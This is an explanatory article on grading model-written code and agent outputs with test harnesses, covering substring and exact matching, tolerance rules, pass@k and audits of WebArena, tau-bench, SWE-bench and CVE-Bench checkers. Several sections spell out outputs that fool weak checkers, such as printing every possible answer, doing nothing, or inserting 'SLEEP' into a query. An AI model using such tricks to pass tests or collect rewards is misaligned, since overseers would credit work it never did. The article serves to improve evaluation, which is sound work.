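# How reliable is checking generated code with test cases? Output matching, time limits and sandboxes

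## How is a generated program judged by running it?

Researchers usually judge a program from a language model by running it. Software called a harness feeds the program a set of inputs, compares each output with a stored answer, and records a verdict. A test case is an input together with either its expected output or a rule for judging the output. The method takes few resources, needs no human reader, and tests what the program does, regardless of how the code is written. However, it passes some incorrect programs and fails some correct ones.

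Teachers were the first to have a machine judge programs by running them. In 1960 Jack Hollingsworth of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute described a grader for programming classes that ran on an IBM 650. According to *Spelunking CACM, vol. 3 (1960)* (2021), a blog post on that paper, the grader loaded a student's compiled program from punched cards, set up input data, ran the program and compared the output with the expected value. If they differed, it stopped and punched a card with the error. Stanford began using grading programs in 1961, and *Automatic Grading Programs* (Forsythe and Wirth, 1965) prints the source code of two. One supplies random data, solves the exercise itself to get the right answer, and tolerates small rounding differences. The other sets a clock that interrupts a student's procedure after a fixed time, so that one endless loop cannot hold up the whole class.

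Programming contests adopted automatic judging on a much larger scale. *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (Wasik, Antczak and colleagues, 2017) describes automatic judging as the key component of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, which dates from 1970. Such systems are usually called "online judges", a term that dates from 2001.

Until 2021, researchers mostly scored code generated by language models on its textual likeness to a reference solution, using measures such as BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words. This works badly because two programs can do the same job with hardly a line in common. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that programs that behaved differently from the reference often got higher BLEU scores than programs that behaved identically. The paper introduced OpenAI's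 model Codex and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems that checks generated programs by running them against an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Two months earlier, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) had published a larger collection that also uses tests, with 10,000 problems and 131,777 test cases, in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*.

### From the reply to the verdict

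One simple task is to read a list of integers and print the number of distinct values. For the list `3 3 7 9 9`, the expected output is `3`. One line of Python solves it: `print(len(set(map(int, input().split()))))`.

A model rarely returns just that line. Its reply often includes an explanation and sometimes several pieces of code, so the harness has to extract the program, and the rules for doing so differ. Codex tended to keep writing after the function was complete, so Chen and colleagues cut its output at the first sign of new material, such as a line beginning with `def` or `class`. Chat models put their code in marked blocks. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) takes the last block in the reply, while *NovelAPIBench* (2026) takes the longest block that is valid Python. If a model writes a long first attempt and ends with a short corrected version, the two rules select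 different programs, and the same reply can pass under one and fail under the other.

Extraction can also damage good code. Some prompts ask for the program inside a JSON string, a structured text format in which a line break must be written as a special code. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models often encode the line breaks twice, and that pass rates drop to nearly zero unless the harness repairs them. Its pipeline logs how it extracted each program so that a formatting failure is not mistaken for a reasoning failure. *EpiCaR* (2026) goes further and adds the function's header when the model has left it out. If a harness finds no code, it usually counts the reply as a failure.

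Next the harness compiles the program, if the language requires it, and runs it, normally in a sandbox (an environment that restricts what the program can do) and under a time limit. The harness sends `3 3 7 9 9` to the program's standard input, the stream that normally carries what a user types. It collects the program's printed output and its exit status, a number that is 0 after a normal finish and nonzero after an error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal version of this process in about twenty lines of Python. The function writes the program and its tests to a temporary folder and runs them as a separate process for at most three seconds. It returns 1 if the exit status is 0, and returns 0 in every other case, including a timeout.

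A correct program can also fail because of how the harness passes it the input. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark built from recent contest problems. Its harness and the program run in the same process, and the harness replaces standard input with an imitation. *GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026) found that one method of reading lines from this imitation returned the first line every time. In a variant of the example, the first line might give the length of the list, `5`, and the second line the numbers. A correct program using that method would read `5` twice, find one distinct value and print `1`, and the harness would mark it wrong.

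The checker is the part of the harness that compares the program's output with the expected output. LiveCodeBench's checker requires an exact match. Other checkers are looser, and the loosest accept any output that contains the expected text (a substring match). If a problem has many valid answers, a custom checker tests whether the output satisfies the problem's conditions.

Each test case thus yields its own result. Contest judges distinguish several kinds. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), which submitted model-written programs to the practice site LeetCode, lists six labels, from "Accepted" to "Memory Limit Exceeded". Most of them reduce to four verdicts: passed, wrong output, crashed or timed out. A fifth verdict, infrastructure error, means that the test harness itself failed. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) sensibly treats a failure to load the test suite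 as no evidence about the program, and does not ask the model for a repair. The twenty-line function above doesn't make this distinction, so a program would get a 0 because of a typing error in the test file.

Finally, the harness combines the test results. Wasik and colleagues formalize the common rule: a program passes only if it passes every test, and otherwise receives the status of the first test it failed. Jain and colleagues apply the all-tests rule with about 17 tests per problem. The alternative is partial credit for each test passed, which can give a much higher score. On the introductory APPS problems, the model GPT-Neo passed about 15% of the test cases but solved only about 4% of the problems completely. Partial credit also rewards useless programs. In the distinct-values task, a program that always prints `3` would get credit for every list with three distinct values.

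### Printed answers and returned values

The programs described so far read text and print text, which Hendrycks and colleagues call the standard input format. In what they call the call-based format, the model writes a function and the harness calls it. For example, the model might receive the header `def count_distinct(values):` and fill in the body. The test is then a line of code, `assert count_distinct([3, 3, 7, 9, 9]) == 3`. An assertion raises an error if its condition is false and does nothing otherwise, so wrong answers and crashes both appear as errors. HumanEval and the LeetCode problems in LiveCodeBench use the call-based format, while the problems LiveCodeBench takes from the contest sites AtCoder and Codeforces use standard input.

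The test format affects which errors count. An assertion compares values, so stray spaces and line breaks don't matter, but they may change the verdict when the test compares printed output. A program that reads standard input must also parse it, because, as *rStar-Coder* (2025) notes, the input arrives as a plain string. A program can therefore use the right algorithm and still fail because it parses the input incorrectly. An assertion, on the other hand, will fail a function that prints the correct answer, such as `3`, but returns nothing. Test cases that compare printed output work for any programming language, whereas assertions need a translation or an adapter for each one.

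### False passes and false failures

The harness can be right or wrong about a correct program, and right or wrong about a faulty one:

| | Judged correct | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct program** | Right verdict | **False failure.** Example: the program works, but a slow machine pushes it past the time limit |
| **Wrong program** | **False pass.** Example: the program counts groups of equal neighbours, and the only test list is sorted | Right verdict |

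The program that falsely passes in the table counts groups of equal neighbours instead of distinct values, which is an easy mistake to make. The input `3 3 7 9 9` has three groups (the 3s, the 7 and the 9s) and three distinct values, so the program prints the expected answer. On `9 3 9` it would also print `3`, but the right answer is `2`.

Most papers call a false pass a "false positive" and a false failure a "false negative". Hendrycks and colleagues do so, as do Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) reverses the terms, so a buggy program that passes all its tests is a false negative. Both usages make sense, because a "positive" can mean either that a test found a bug or that a program was accepted. Readers who compare error rates across papers have to check which meaning is used.

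Papers also use different denominators for the false positive rate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) defines it as the probability that a wrong program passes, and the true positive rate as the probability that a correct program passes. (The true negative rate, the share of wrong programs that the harness rejects, is one minus the false positive rate.) Li and colleagues used the same name for a different estimate, the share of passing programs that are wrong. The two figures can differ widely. Suppose 10 of 100 programs are correct, and a harness passes all 10 along with 9 of the 90 wrong ones. The false positive rate is 10% under the *Rate or Fate?* definition, because 9 of the 90 wrong programs pass, but 47% under Li and colleagues' definition, because 9 of the 19 passing programs are wrong.

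### Why passing every test is not a proof

Any test suite covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs. There are ten billion lists of five whole numbers between 1 and 100, and the task allows longer lists and larger numbers. A useless program could pass any finite suite by storing the answers to its inputs and printing `0` for everything else. Nobody writes such a program by accident, but the neighbour-counting program shows that an honest mistake can also produce the right answer on every input that somebody thought to try.

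On Codeforces, competitors earn points by "hacking" one another's submissions, which means finding an input that breaks a program after it has passed the judge's own tests. Hort and Moonen collected 288,617 successful hacks covering 5,578 problems. Adding tests catches more wrong programs, and *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) extended HumanEval to about eighty times as many. However, a program that passes all of them can still fail on an untested input.

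*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) cites Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it is correct. Particular programs can still be proved correct, and the proof for the one-line solution above would be short. But a proof needs an exact specification, and most benchmark problems are written in ordinary prose. A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one, because a single wrong answer shows that a program is incorrect, provided the expected output is right and the harness worked properly.

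### Scores, selection and rewards

Researchers put the verdict to three uses. The best known is scoring models, and the standard score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes the tests. One could measure it by generating k programs per problem and seeing whether any passes, but the result would jump about from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n, count the c programs that pass, and compute

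$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over all problems. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k programs that contain only failures. With 10 programs of which 3 pass, pass@1 is 3/10. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs from ten and 21 ways to choose five failures from the seven available, so the score is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. A tempting shortcut is to take the pass rate of 0.3 and compute 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 83%; Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased. Their formula is still in use, for instance as the main metric of *CodeForge-MA* (2026).

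Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem (k = 1) and 70.2% with 100 attempts (k = 100). A score at high k measures what a model can produce when something else can pick out a correct attempt, and in this calculation the test suite does that. The score counts programs that pass the tests, so it includes any wrong programs that pass and leaves out any correct ones that fail.

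The second use of tests is to select among generated programs. AlphaCode, the contest-programming system of Li and colleagues, generates up to a million programs for a problem and runs them on the example tests in the problem statement, usually one or two. This removes about 99% of the programs. The system then groups the rest by behaviour and submits at most ten to the hidden tests. Gao and colleagues use example tests in a loop. A model writes a program, the harness runs it on the public tests, and the harness returns the first failing case to the model for another try.

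The third use is training. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely, and the verdict can serve directly as the reward, with 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) observes that such training treats a pass as ground truth. If the only test list is `3 3 7 9 9`, the neighbour-counting program earns the same reward as the correct one every time the model writes it.

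## What goes wrong when the checker looks for the answer anywhere in the output?

Substring match passes an output if the expected text occurs anywhere in it. In Python, the rule is `expected in output`. People choose it because programs written by language models often print more than the problem asked for. A model may write `print("Distinct values:", n)` or call `input("Enter the list: ")`, which prints a prompt before reading anything. For the list `3 3 7 9 9`, the `print` call outputs `Distinct values: 3`. A checker that requires exactly `3` fails this output, but substring match passes it.

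The rule also costs almost nothing to run. Guild currently uses it in *outputMatches*, a check for the final output of AI agents. Its documentation recommends comparing text directly wherever an answer can be recognized without reasoning, because this avoids the delay and expense of asking a language model to judge.

Substring matching works well in some settings. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) used it to grade short factual answers, and a manual audit of 200 randomly chosen verdicts found no mistakes, although a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 1.5%. The models had instructions to give short, exact answers, and wrong answers typically didn't contain the right one. For example, when asked where in England Judi Dench was born, a model might answer "Birmingham" instead of "York". Substring matching is less suited to programs because their answers are often small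 numbers, which also turn up inside other output.

### Why printing more always helps

Adding text before or after a passing output can never make it fail, because the longer text still contains the answer. If the answer is `3`, a program that prints `3` and then `4` passes. A sound checker would fail that program for giving two answers to a question that has only one.

Taken to the extreme, the defect makes the task trivial. The following line prints every whole number from 0 up to the length of the list:

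`print(*range(len(input().split()) + 1))`

For the example, the program prints `0 1 2 3 4 5`. A list can't have more distinct values than entries, so the right answer is always among the printed numbers. The program passes every possible test for this task without using the values in the list.

Programs with accidental bugs can also pass. If a bug makes a program print `13` for the example, the checker finds the `3` in it, and `30`, `-3` and `0.3` pass for the same reason. A program that prints the input back also passes, since `3 3 7 9 9` begins with a 3. This can easily happen when a model leaves a debugging line in its code.

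How likely is an unrelated output to pass by luck? Suppose a faulty program prints six random digits and the expected answer is one digit. Each printed digit differs from the expected one with probability 0.9, so the chance that the expected digit appears at least once is

$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 0.47$$

A two-digit answer is much less likely than a one-digit answer to appear by chance. In six random digits, it could start at any of five positions, with a 1 in 100 chance at each, or about 5% in total. For a three-digit answer, the chance is about 0.4%. Longer outputs make accidental matches more likely, and twenty random digits contain a given digit 88% of the time.

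Adding tests makes it less likely that a program passes by luck. If a problem has ten tests with one-digit answers, a program that prints six fresh random digits each time passes all ten about once in 2,000 attempts. But extra tests don't catch the program that prints every number up to the length of the list, because its output always contains the answer. The same is true of a program that always prints `YES NO` for a yes-or-no problem.

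### Words, error messages and empty strings

Words cause the same problem as digits. If the expected output is `NO`, a program that prints `UNKNOWN` passes because `UNKNOWN` contains `NO`. Ignoring case, which Guild offers as an option, produces more false matches, since `NO` then also matches part of `cannot`, `another` and `Note`. Negation is worse because a program can pass by printing the opposite of the right answer. If the expected output is `valid`, both `not valid` and `invalid` pass.

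In languages written without spaces, a match can also straddle two words. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) studied whether a planted web page can make a model recommend an invented brand, and it detected the brands by their first two Chinese characters. Its audit of this rule includes two harmless phrases, "sunrise and cloud-sea" and "image quality and cloud service". In Chinese, both contain 和云, which is the word for "and" followed by the first character of the next word.

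Error messages are another source of stray text. A program has two output streams, standard output for its results and standard error for messages about what went wrong. Some harnesses merge the two before they search. Suppose a model misreads the distinct-values task and tries to convert the whole input line into a single number with `int(input())`. Python stops the program with this message:

`ValueError: invalid literal for int() with base 10: '3 3 7 9 9'`

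The error message includes the input, which contains a `3`. The program crashed without computing anything, but it passes unless the harness also checks the exit status. The lines Python prints above the message include line numbers, which add more digits that could match.

Finally, substring matching accepts any output when the expected answer is empty, because every string contains the empty string. In Python, `"" in output` is true for any output, including none. An expected answer can be empty by mistake, because a file is missing or nobody filled in a field. It can also be intentionally empty, since some problems ask a program to print nothing when no solution exists, and the checker will then wrongly accept a program that prints something.

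Even a checker that looks for the answer anywhere in the output rejects some correct answers. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) lists cases in which a model was marked wrong because it gave the right name in a different grammatical form or the right date in different wording.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The best-known audit of such checkers covers benchmarks for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using websites, databases and other tools. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up a list of requirements for these benchmarks, based on 17 widely used ones and earlier reports of faults. They then scored ten of the benchmarks against the list.

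Five of the items concern text comparison. Two apply to both whole-string and substring matching. The checker should accept expressions that mean the same as the expected answer and tolerate redundant words. The other three apply only to substring matching. The checker should handle negation and reject a response that lists every possible answer, and the expected answer should be too complex to guess. Two of the ten benchmarks, WebArena and τ-bench, use substring matching for part of their grading. Both met the first two requirements and failed the other three.

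WebArena and τ-bench judge agents' answers and actions rather than programs, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often a wrong program passes its tests. But they provide the most careful measurements of how much a trivial response can score when the checker looks for the answer anywhere in the output. Two of the figures, 5.2% for WebArena and 38% for τ-bench, are sometimes attributed to string matching, but in both cases the paper's details suggest mostly other causes.

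**WebArena** has 812 tasks on copies of real kinds of website, such as a shop and a forum. Zhu and colleagues say in their introduction that it overestimates agents by 5.2% because of problems in its string matching. Their detailed findings give a range of 1.4% to 5.2% and name two causes. Substring matching ignores extra content, so an agent can include irrelevant information and still succeed. In addition, a language model that judges some tasks accepts an empty reply where the expected answer is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues do not say how much each cause contributes, so 5.2% is an upper limit for substring matching. They do report that an agent that does nothing can pass 4.4% of tasks, which suggests that the judge is responsible for most of the overestimate.

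The example usually given with the figure is also the judge's mistake. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post that summarizes the work, describes an agent that was asked how long a journey takes and answered "45 + 8 minutes". WebArena marked this correct, although the right answer was 63 minutes. Substring matching would have rejected the agent's answer because it doesn't contain "63".

Substring errors could still affect many WebArena tasks. According to *Surfer 2* (2025), 176 tasks only require the answer to include certain text, while 45 require an exact match. But the checker also fails some correct runs. For *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people recheck every failed run by GPT 5.5 on a 165-task subset, under four settings. The reviewers overturned 9 to 14 failures per setting, raising the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage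 points. Some of these failures occurred because the text comparison was too strict. The reviewers did not recheck passes, so they could not have found false ones. *cotomi Act* (2026) found both false passes and false failures in WebArena's automatic scores, and had three annotators check every verdict on the 179 tasks it used.

In τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. The checker compares the final state of the company's database with the expected state, and on some tasks it also searches the agent's messages for required text. Some customers ask for something that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the expected result is an unchanged database, and these tasks require no particular text. An agent that does and says nothing therefore passes them, which is how it scores 38% on the airline tasks, compared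 with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

Substring matching accounts for none of the 38%, because the checker has no text to look for on these tasks. This is similar to having an empty expected string, but a stricter comparison would not fix it. The tasks would have to check that the agent did or said something that shows it understood the request.

Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that outputs all the data it can reach. Comparing it with the do-nothing agent isolates the effect of substring match:

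| | Airline tasks passed | Retail tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Agent that outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |
| Difference | 2 points | 3.6 points |

The differences agree with the paper's count of tasks that are checked for text copied from the database, which is 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks. Substring matching therefore accounts for a small part of the total on the airline tasks and over a third of it on the retail tasks.

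The larger fault remained after the audit. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The reference solution leaves the database unchanged on 24 airline tasks, and 23 of these require no text either, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks on those 23.

### Reading test results out of a log

A harness can make the same kind of error when it searches a log for signs of success. Zhu and colleagues found this error in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. In one type of attack, the attacker makes a database pause and infers information from the delay. The checker counted this attack as successful if the command `SLEEP` appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if it caused no pause. This check inflated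 scores by 32.5 percentage points, far more than substring matching did in either WebArena or τ-bench.

Checkers that search source code have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues describe a task in the benchmark Agents' Last Exam that asks for a statistical analysis of survival times. The checker looks for five text patterns in the analysis script but never runs the script. One line of code that does nothing can satisfy all five. The checker accepted a solution whose survival times were random numbers.

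SWE-bench is the important case for generated programs. It is a benchmark in which a model must fix reported faults in 12 open-source Python projects. The harness applies the model's patch (a set of edits to the code) and runs the project's own tests. Each task lists the tests that must pass. The harness checks whether they passed by searching the printed log with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. Each project has its own log parser, averaging 23 lines of code.

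Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that these parsers often misread the log. The web framework Django normally logs a test's name followed by `... ok`. But if the test has a description, the name appears on one line, and the description and `... ok` appear on the next. The parser took whatever came before `... ok` as the name, so it recorded `test_immutable_content_type` as "Regression for #9362". In another Django task it misread 55 tests, recording one as "Tests altering of the primary key."

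A wrong test name can cause problems even if the parser makes the same mistake every time, because the parser stores results by name. If two tests had the same description, they would share one entry, and a pass could hide a failure. Tests whose names the parser garbles or misses can also drop out of the list of tests that must pass.

Yu and colleagues wrote a parser that looks back through the preceding lines until it finds a real test name. They used it to correct the lists of required tests and then judged the submitted patches again. SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified are two smaller selections from the benchmark, and people had reviewed Verified by hand:

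| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with errors in the list of required tests | 164 of 300 | 271 of 500 |
| Wrong patches that had passed because of the parser | 64 | 79 |

More than half the tasks contained a parsing error, but many of these errors changed no verdict. The wrong patches in the table are counted separately from those that passed because the tests were too weak, but some patches belong to both groups. The paper's totals imply that stronger tests also rejected about 58 of the 64 patches in Lite, but only about 2 of the 79 in Verified. Better tests alone would therefore have missed nearly all the false passes that the parser caused in Verified.

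The obvious fix is to have the test software write its results in a structured format. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) uses a standard parser for each test framework instead of one for each project. For some frameworks, the parser reads JSON or XML, where every value is labelled, so it can't mistake a description for a name. However, each framework still needs its own parser, and some frameworks can't produce structured reports.

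### Repairs and what they cost

Two common fixes still allow extra text but restrict where the answer may appear. The table shows their verdicts on several outputs for the list `3 3 7 9 9`, with wrong verdicts in bold.

| Output | Correct answer? | Substring match | Word boundaries | Marked answer line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ANSWER: 3` | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| `3` | Yes | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
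| `13` | No | **Pass** | Fail | Fail |
| `-3` | No | **Pass** | **Pass** | Fail |
| `3 3 7 9 9` | No | **Pass** | **Pass** | Fail |
| `0 1 2 3 4 5` | No | **Pass** | **Pass** | Fail |

The checker can require **word boundaries**, meaning that no letter or digit touches the expected text on either side. In most pattern languages, this means writing `\b3\b` instead of `3`. This quick change prevents the false matches in `13` and `UNKNOWN`. The checker still accepts the echoed input, the list of all answers and `not valid`, because each contains the expected text as a separate word. It also accepts `-3` and `3.7`, because the minus sign and the decimal point are not letters or digits.

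Word boundaries can also make correct programs fail. If the expected answer is `-3`, the pattern `\b-3\b` doesn't match the output `-3`, because a boundary needs a letter or digit on one side and there is none before the minus sign. Chinese text has no spaces between words, so the pattern may also miss an expected word in the middle of a sentence.

The problem can ask the program to print its answer on a marked line, such as one that begins with `ANSWER:`. The checker compares only what follows the marker, so it allows any amount of other text and still rejects every wrong output in the table. If an output has several marked lines, the checker can use the last one or reject the output. It shouldn't accept a match on any of them, because a program could then pass by printing a marked line for each possible answer.

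However, a correct program fails if it leaves out the marker. Zhu and colleagues found that some existing checkers require a marker that the model isn't told about, and they recommend stating every format requirement in the task. Old contest problems don't mention a marker, so somebody has to add the instruction to each one. A model's score then partly reflects whether it follows that instruction.

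*WebArena Verified* applies this idea on a large scale. It replaces substring matching with comparisons that depend on the type of the answer, and it requires agents to reply in JSON with a separate field for the data. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation, the agent must also name the operation it carried out and report a status, such as success or "not found", so a bare "N/A" no longer covers every task that can't be done. The new version, which required a review of all 812 tasks, reduced false failures by about 11% on the agent its developers tested.

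**A language model as judge.** *Surfer 2* replaced WebArena's text comparisons with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. These judges can detect a negation or a list of alternatives, but each verdict takes five model calls, and the judges can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested the single model judge of another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, by giving it identical input twice. Its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks, and on 47 tasks it rejected a correct answer that was worded differently. A vote should reduce some of this variation, but it can't correct a mistake that all five judges share. For a problem with one definite answer, such as the number of distinct values, a judge adds a risk of error without any benefit.

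Guild's check requires the expected text to be non-empty. If it is supposed to fetch the text from stored data and finds none, it records an abstention rather than a pass or a failure, with a code that points to a faulty set-up. This matches the verdict "infrastructure error" and takes very little effort to add. Whoever runs the tests then has to report how many dropped out, and problems whose correct output is empty need an exact comparison. It is just as easy to leave standard error out of the search and fail any program with a nonzero exit status, which stops a program from passing because it crashed with an error message that quotes its input.

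**Trying known wrong outputs.** Anyone can test a new rule before using it by running it on a table of wrong outputs like the one above. The most useful entries are those that earlier checkers wrongly accepted: an empty output, the input repeated, an error message, every possible answer, and the right answer with a "not" in front. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* ran a similar test of its search for brand names. It searched answers that models had given without seeing any planted page, and found no false matches in 275 cases.

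Another quick way to find false passes is to run both substring match and exact comparison on the same outputs. Any output that equals the expected text also contains it, so the two rules can disagree only when substring match passes an output that exact comparison fails. A person can read a sample of these outputs. Some will be correct answers with a label, and the rest are false passes. This check doesn't settle how strict the final comparison should be, since exact comparison also makes errors.

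Zhang and colleagues use a more thorough version to decide whether they can trust a benchmark's checker. The checker must accept a reference solution and reject an attempt that does nothing. It must also reject near-misses, made by removing one step from the reference solution or slightly changing one value, but a harmless addition must not turn a pass into a failure. They also delete one condition from the checker and see whether any of the prepared solutions exposes the gap. If none does, the collection is too weak to test that condition well.

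In Agents' Last Exam, this kind of testing confirmed defects in the checkers of 27 out of 82 tasks. Of the 158 suspected faults that survived a second review, 91 made a checker too lenient and 29 made it too strict. The work is slow, because a person has to settle every disagreement between the intended verdict and the actual one. Zhang and colleagues also caution that passing shows only that a checker can separate the solutions they built, and an agent may produce one that nobody thought of.

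## Why are correct programs marked wrong, and how should outputs be compared?

Exact comparison avoids the false passes of substring match, but it also fails programs whose answers are right. The expected output is normally the text that one reference solution printed. Another correct program may print the same answer in a different form, or a different answer that is equally valid. Exact comparison fails every output in this table:

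| Cause | Expected output | Program prints | Substring match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing space | `3` | `3` followed by a space | Pass |
| Input prompt | `3` | `Enter the list: 3` | Pass |
| Letter case | `YES` | `Yes` | **Fail** |
| Number format | `0.50` | `0.5` | **Fail** |
| Rounding | `0.666667` | `0.6666666666666666` | **Fail** |
| Order of items | `3 7 9` | `9 3 7` | **Fail** |
| Several valid answers | `1 2 3 4` | `1 3 2 4` | **Fail** |

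The list `3 7 9` comes from a task that asks for the distinct values in any order. The last example is a schedule for four jobs, in which jobs 2 and 3 can come in either order.

Substring match passes only the trailing space and the prompt, and only because the answer fits on one line. Suppose the input holds two lists and the expected output is `3` on one line and `4` on the next. If the program prints a space after the `3`, the output no longer contains the expected text, because the space comes between the `3` and the line break. A prompt before the `4` also breaks the match. With number formats, the verdict depends on which text is longer. An output of `0.50` passes if the expected text is `0.5`, but `0.5` fails if the expected text is `0.50`.

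Some of these failures are fair, such as when a problem requires exactly two decimals and a program prints `0.5`. In a contest, the programmer can fix the format and resubmit a few minutes later, but a benchmark that takes one program per problem counts the formatting error as a failure to solve the problem.

### Comparison rules from strict to loose

Most checkers use one or more of five rules. Each looser rule removes some false failures but adds some false passes.

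| Rule | What the checker does | False failure it removes | False pass it admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Compares every character | None | None, if the expected output is right |
| Trimmed | Ignores spaces and line breaks at the ends of the output, or of each line | `3` followed by a space | A triangle of stars printed without its indentation |
| Token by token | Splits both texts at spaces and line breaks, then compares the pieces (tokens) in order | Two spaces between numbers, or one number per line | A grid of 2 rows and 3 columns printed as 3 rows and 2 columns |
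| Numeric with tolerance | Compares numbers by value and allows a small difference | `0.5` for `0.50`, and differences in rounding | A count that is off by one, if the count is large |
| Unordered | Ignores the order of the tokens or lines | `9 3 7` for `3 7 9` | An unsorted list in a sorting task |

A checker can also ignore letter case under any of these rules. Codio's *Standard Code Test*, a grading tool for programming courses, has an option for this. Ignoring case is harmless for yes-or-no answers but can make the tests useless for a task about text. If the task is to swap capital and small letters, a program that prints its input unchanged passes every test.

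None of the five rules helps with an input prompt, because the prompt adds words that the expected output doesn't contain. A Python harness can avoid the problem by replacing `input` with a version that reads a line and prints nothing. Otherwise, the problem statement has to require that the program print only the answer, or print it on a marked line.

**Numeric tolerance.** Computers store most fractions only approximately, so two correct programs that add the same numbers in a different order can disagree in the last digits. Let *a* be the number that the program printed and *b* the expected number. The usual rule accepts *a* if

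$$|a-b| \le \max(\varepsilon_{\text{abs}},\ \varepsilon_{\text{rel}}\,|b|)$$

where ε_abs is the absolute tolerance, a fixed amount, and ε_rel is the relative tolerance, a fraction of the expected number. With both set to one millionth, `0.6666666666666666` passes against `0.666667`, because the two numbers differ by only about a third of a millionth.

Both tolerances in the rule are necessary. If the expected answer is 0, the relative part is also 0, so without the absolute part, a program that prints `0.00000000000000006` because of a rounding error would fail. Python's `math.isclose` rejects such an answer by default because its absolute tolerance is 0 unless the caller sets one. The relative part is necessary for large answers. Near one trillion, the standard 64-bit format can represent only numbers about 0.0001 apart, so an ordinary program can't reliably meet an absolute tolerance of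 one millionth.

The tolerance must also allow for rounding in the expected output. If the stored answer is `0.667`, a program that prints `0.666667` is more accurate but fails at a tolerance of one millionth.

A small mistake in a checker's code can make it accept invalid output. In many languages, dividing zero by zero produces a special value called NaN ("not a number"), and checking whether NaN is greater or less than anything always gives "false". A checker that rejects an output when its difference from the expected answer is greater than the tolerance will therefore accept NaN. Accepting an output only when the difference is within the tolerance prevents this.

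The two common ways to ignore order when comparing lists treat repeated items differently. An automatic-marking guide from the University of Waterloo suggests sorting both lists first. Sorting keeps repeats, so `3 7 9 9` still fails against `3 7 9`. The other way is to turn both lists into sets. A set holds each item only once, so `3 7 9 9` passes against `3 7 9`.

A harness can use different comparison rules for different problems. Token-by-token comparison suits most tasks that ask for a number or a word. A tolerance makes sense if the answer is a fraction or a measurement, and the problem statement often specifies one. The checker should ignore order only if the statement allows any order. Choosing a rule for each problem takes more work than applying one to all of them, because somebody has to read each problem.

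### What the APPS and LiveCodeBench harnesses compare

APPS takes the opposite approach. Its harness uses the same code for problems from several coding websites. For programs that print their answers, the code published by Hendrycks and colleagues tries a series of comparisons and passes the output as soon as one of them succeeds:

1. It trims the whole output, then each line of it, and compares the text with the expected output.
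2. It drops empty lines and compares the remaining lines in order.
3. If every line holds a single number, it compares the numbers with a tolerance.
4. It turns each line into a set of tokens and compares the collection of sets, ignoring the order of the lines and any repeated lines.
5. It repeats the set comparison after rounding every number to three decimals.

So APPS does fall back on unordered sets, and it does so for every problem that reads and prints text, whether or not order matters. Under this code, all of the following wrong outputs pass:

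| Task | Expected output | Wrong output that passes | Comparison that passes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a list | `3 3 7 9 9` | `9 3 7 3 9` | Sets |
| Answer four yes-or-no questions, one per line | `YES`, `NO`, `YES`, `YES` | `NO`, `YES`, `NO`, `NO` | Sets |
| Count something | `250000` | `250001` | Tolerance |
| Compute a probability | `0.0004` | `0` | Rounded sets |

In the sorting task, a program that prints its input line unchanged passes every test. Contest problems also often put many small questions into one input. When the answers are yes or no, a program that gets every question wrong passes any test in which both answers occur, and so does a program that prints `YES` and `NO` once each, however many questions there are.

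The off-by-one count passes because the harness uses NumPy's `allclose` function with its default settings. The function adds an absolute and a relative tolerance, so it accepts a difference of up to 0.00000001 + 0.00001 × |*b*|, where *b* is the expected answer. For an expected answer of 100,000, this allows a difference of 1. Many contest problems ask for the remainder of a huge count after division by 1,000,000,007, so the answers are often in the hundreds of millions. If the expected answer is 500,000,000, any number within 5,000 of it passes.

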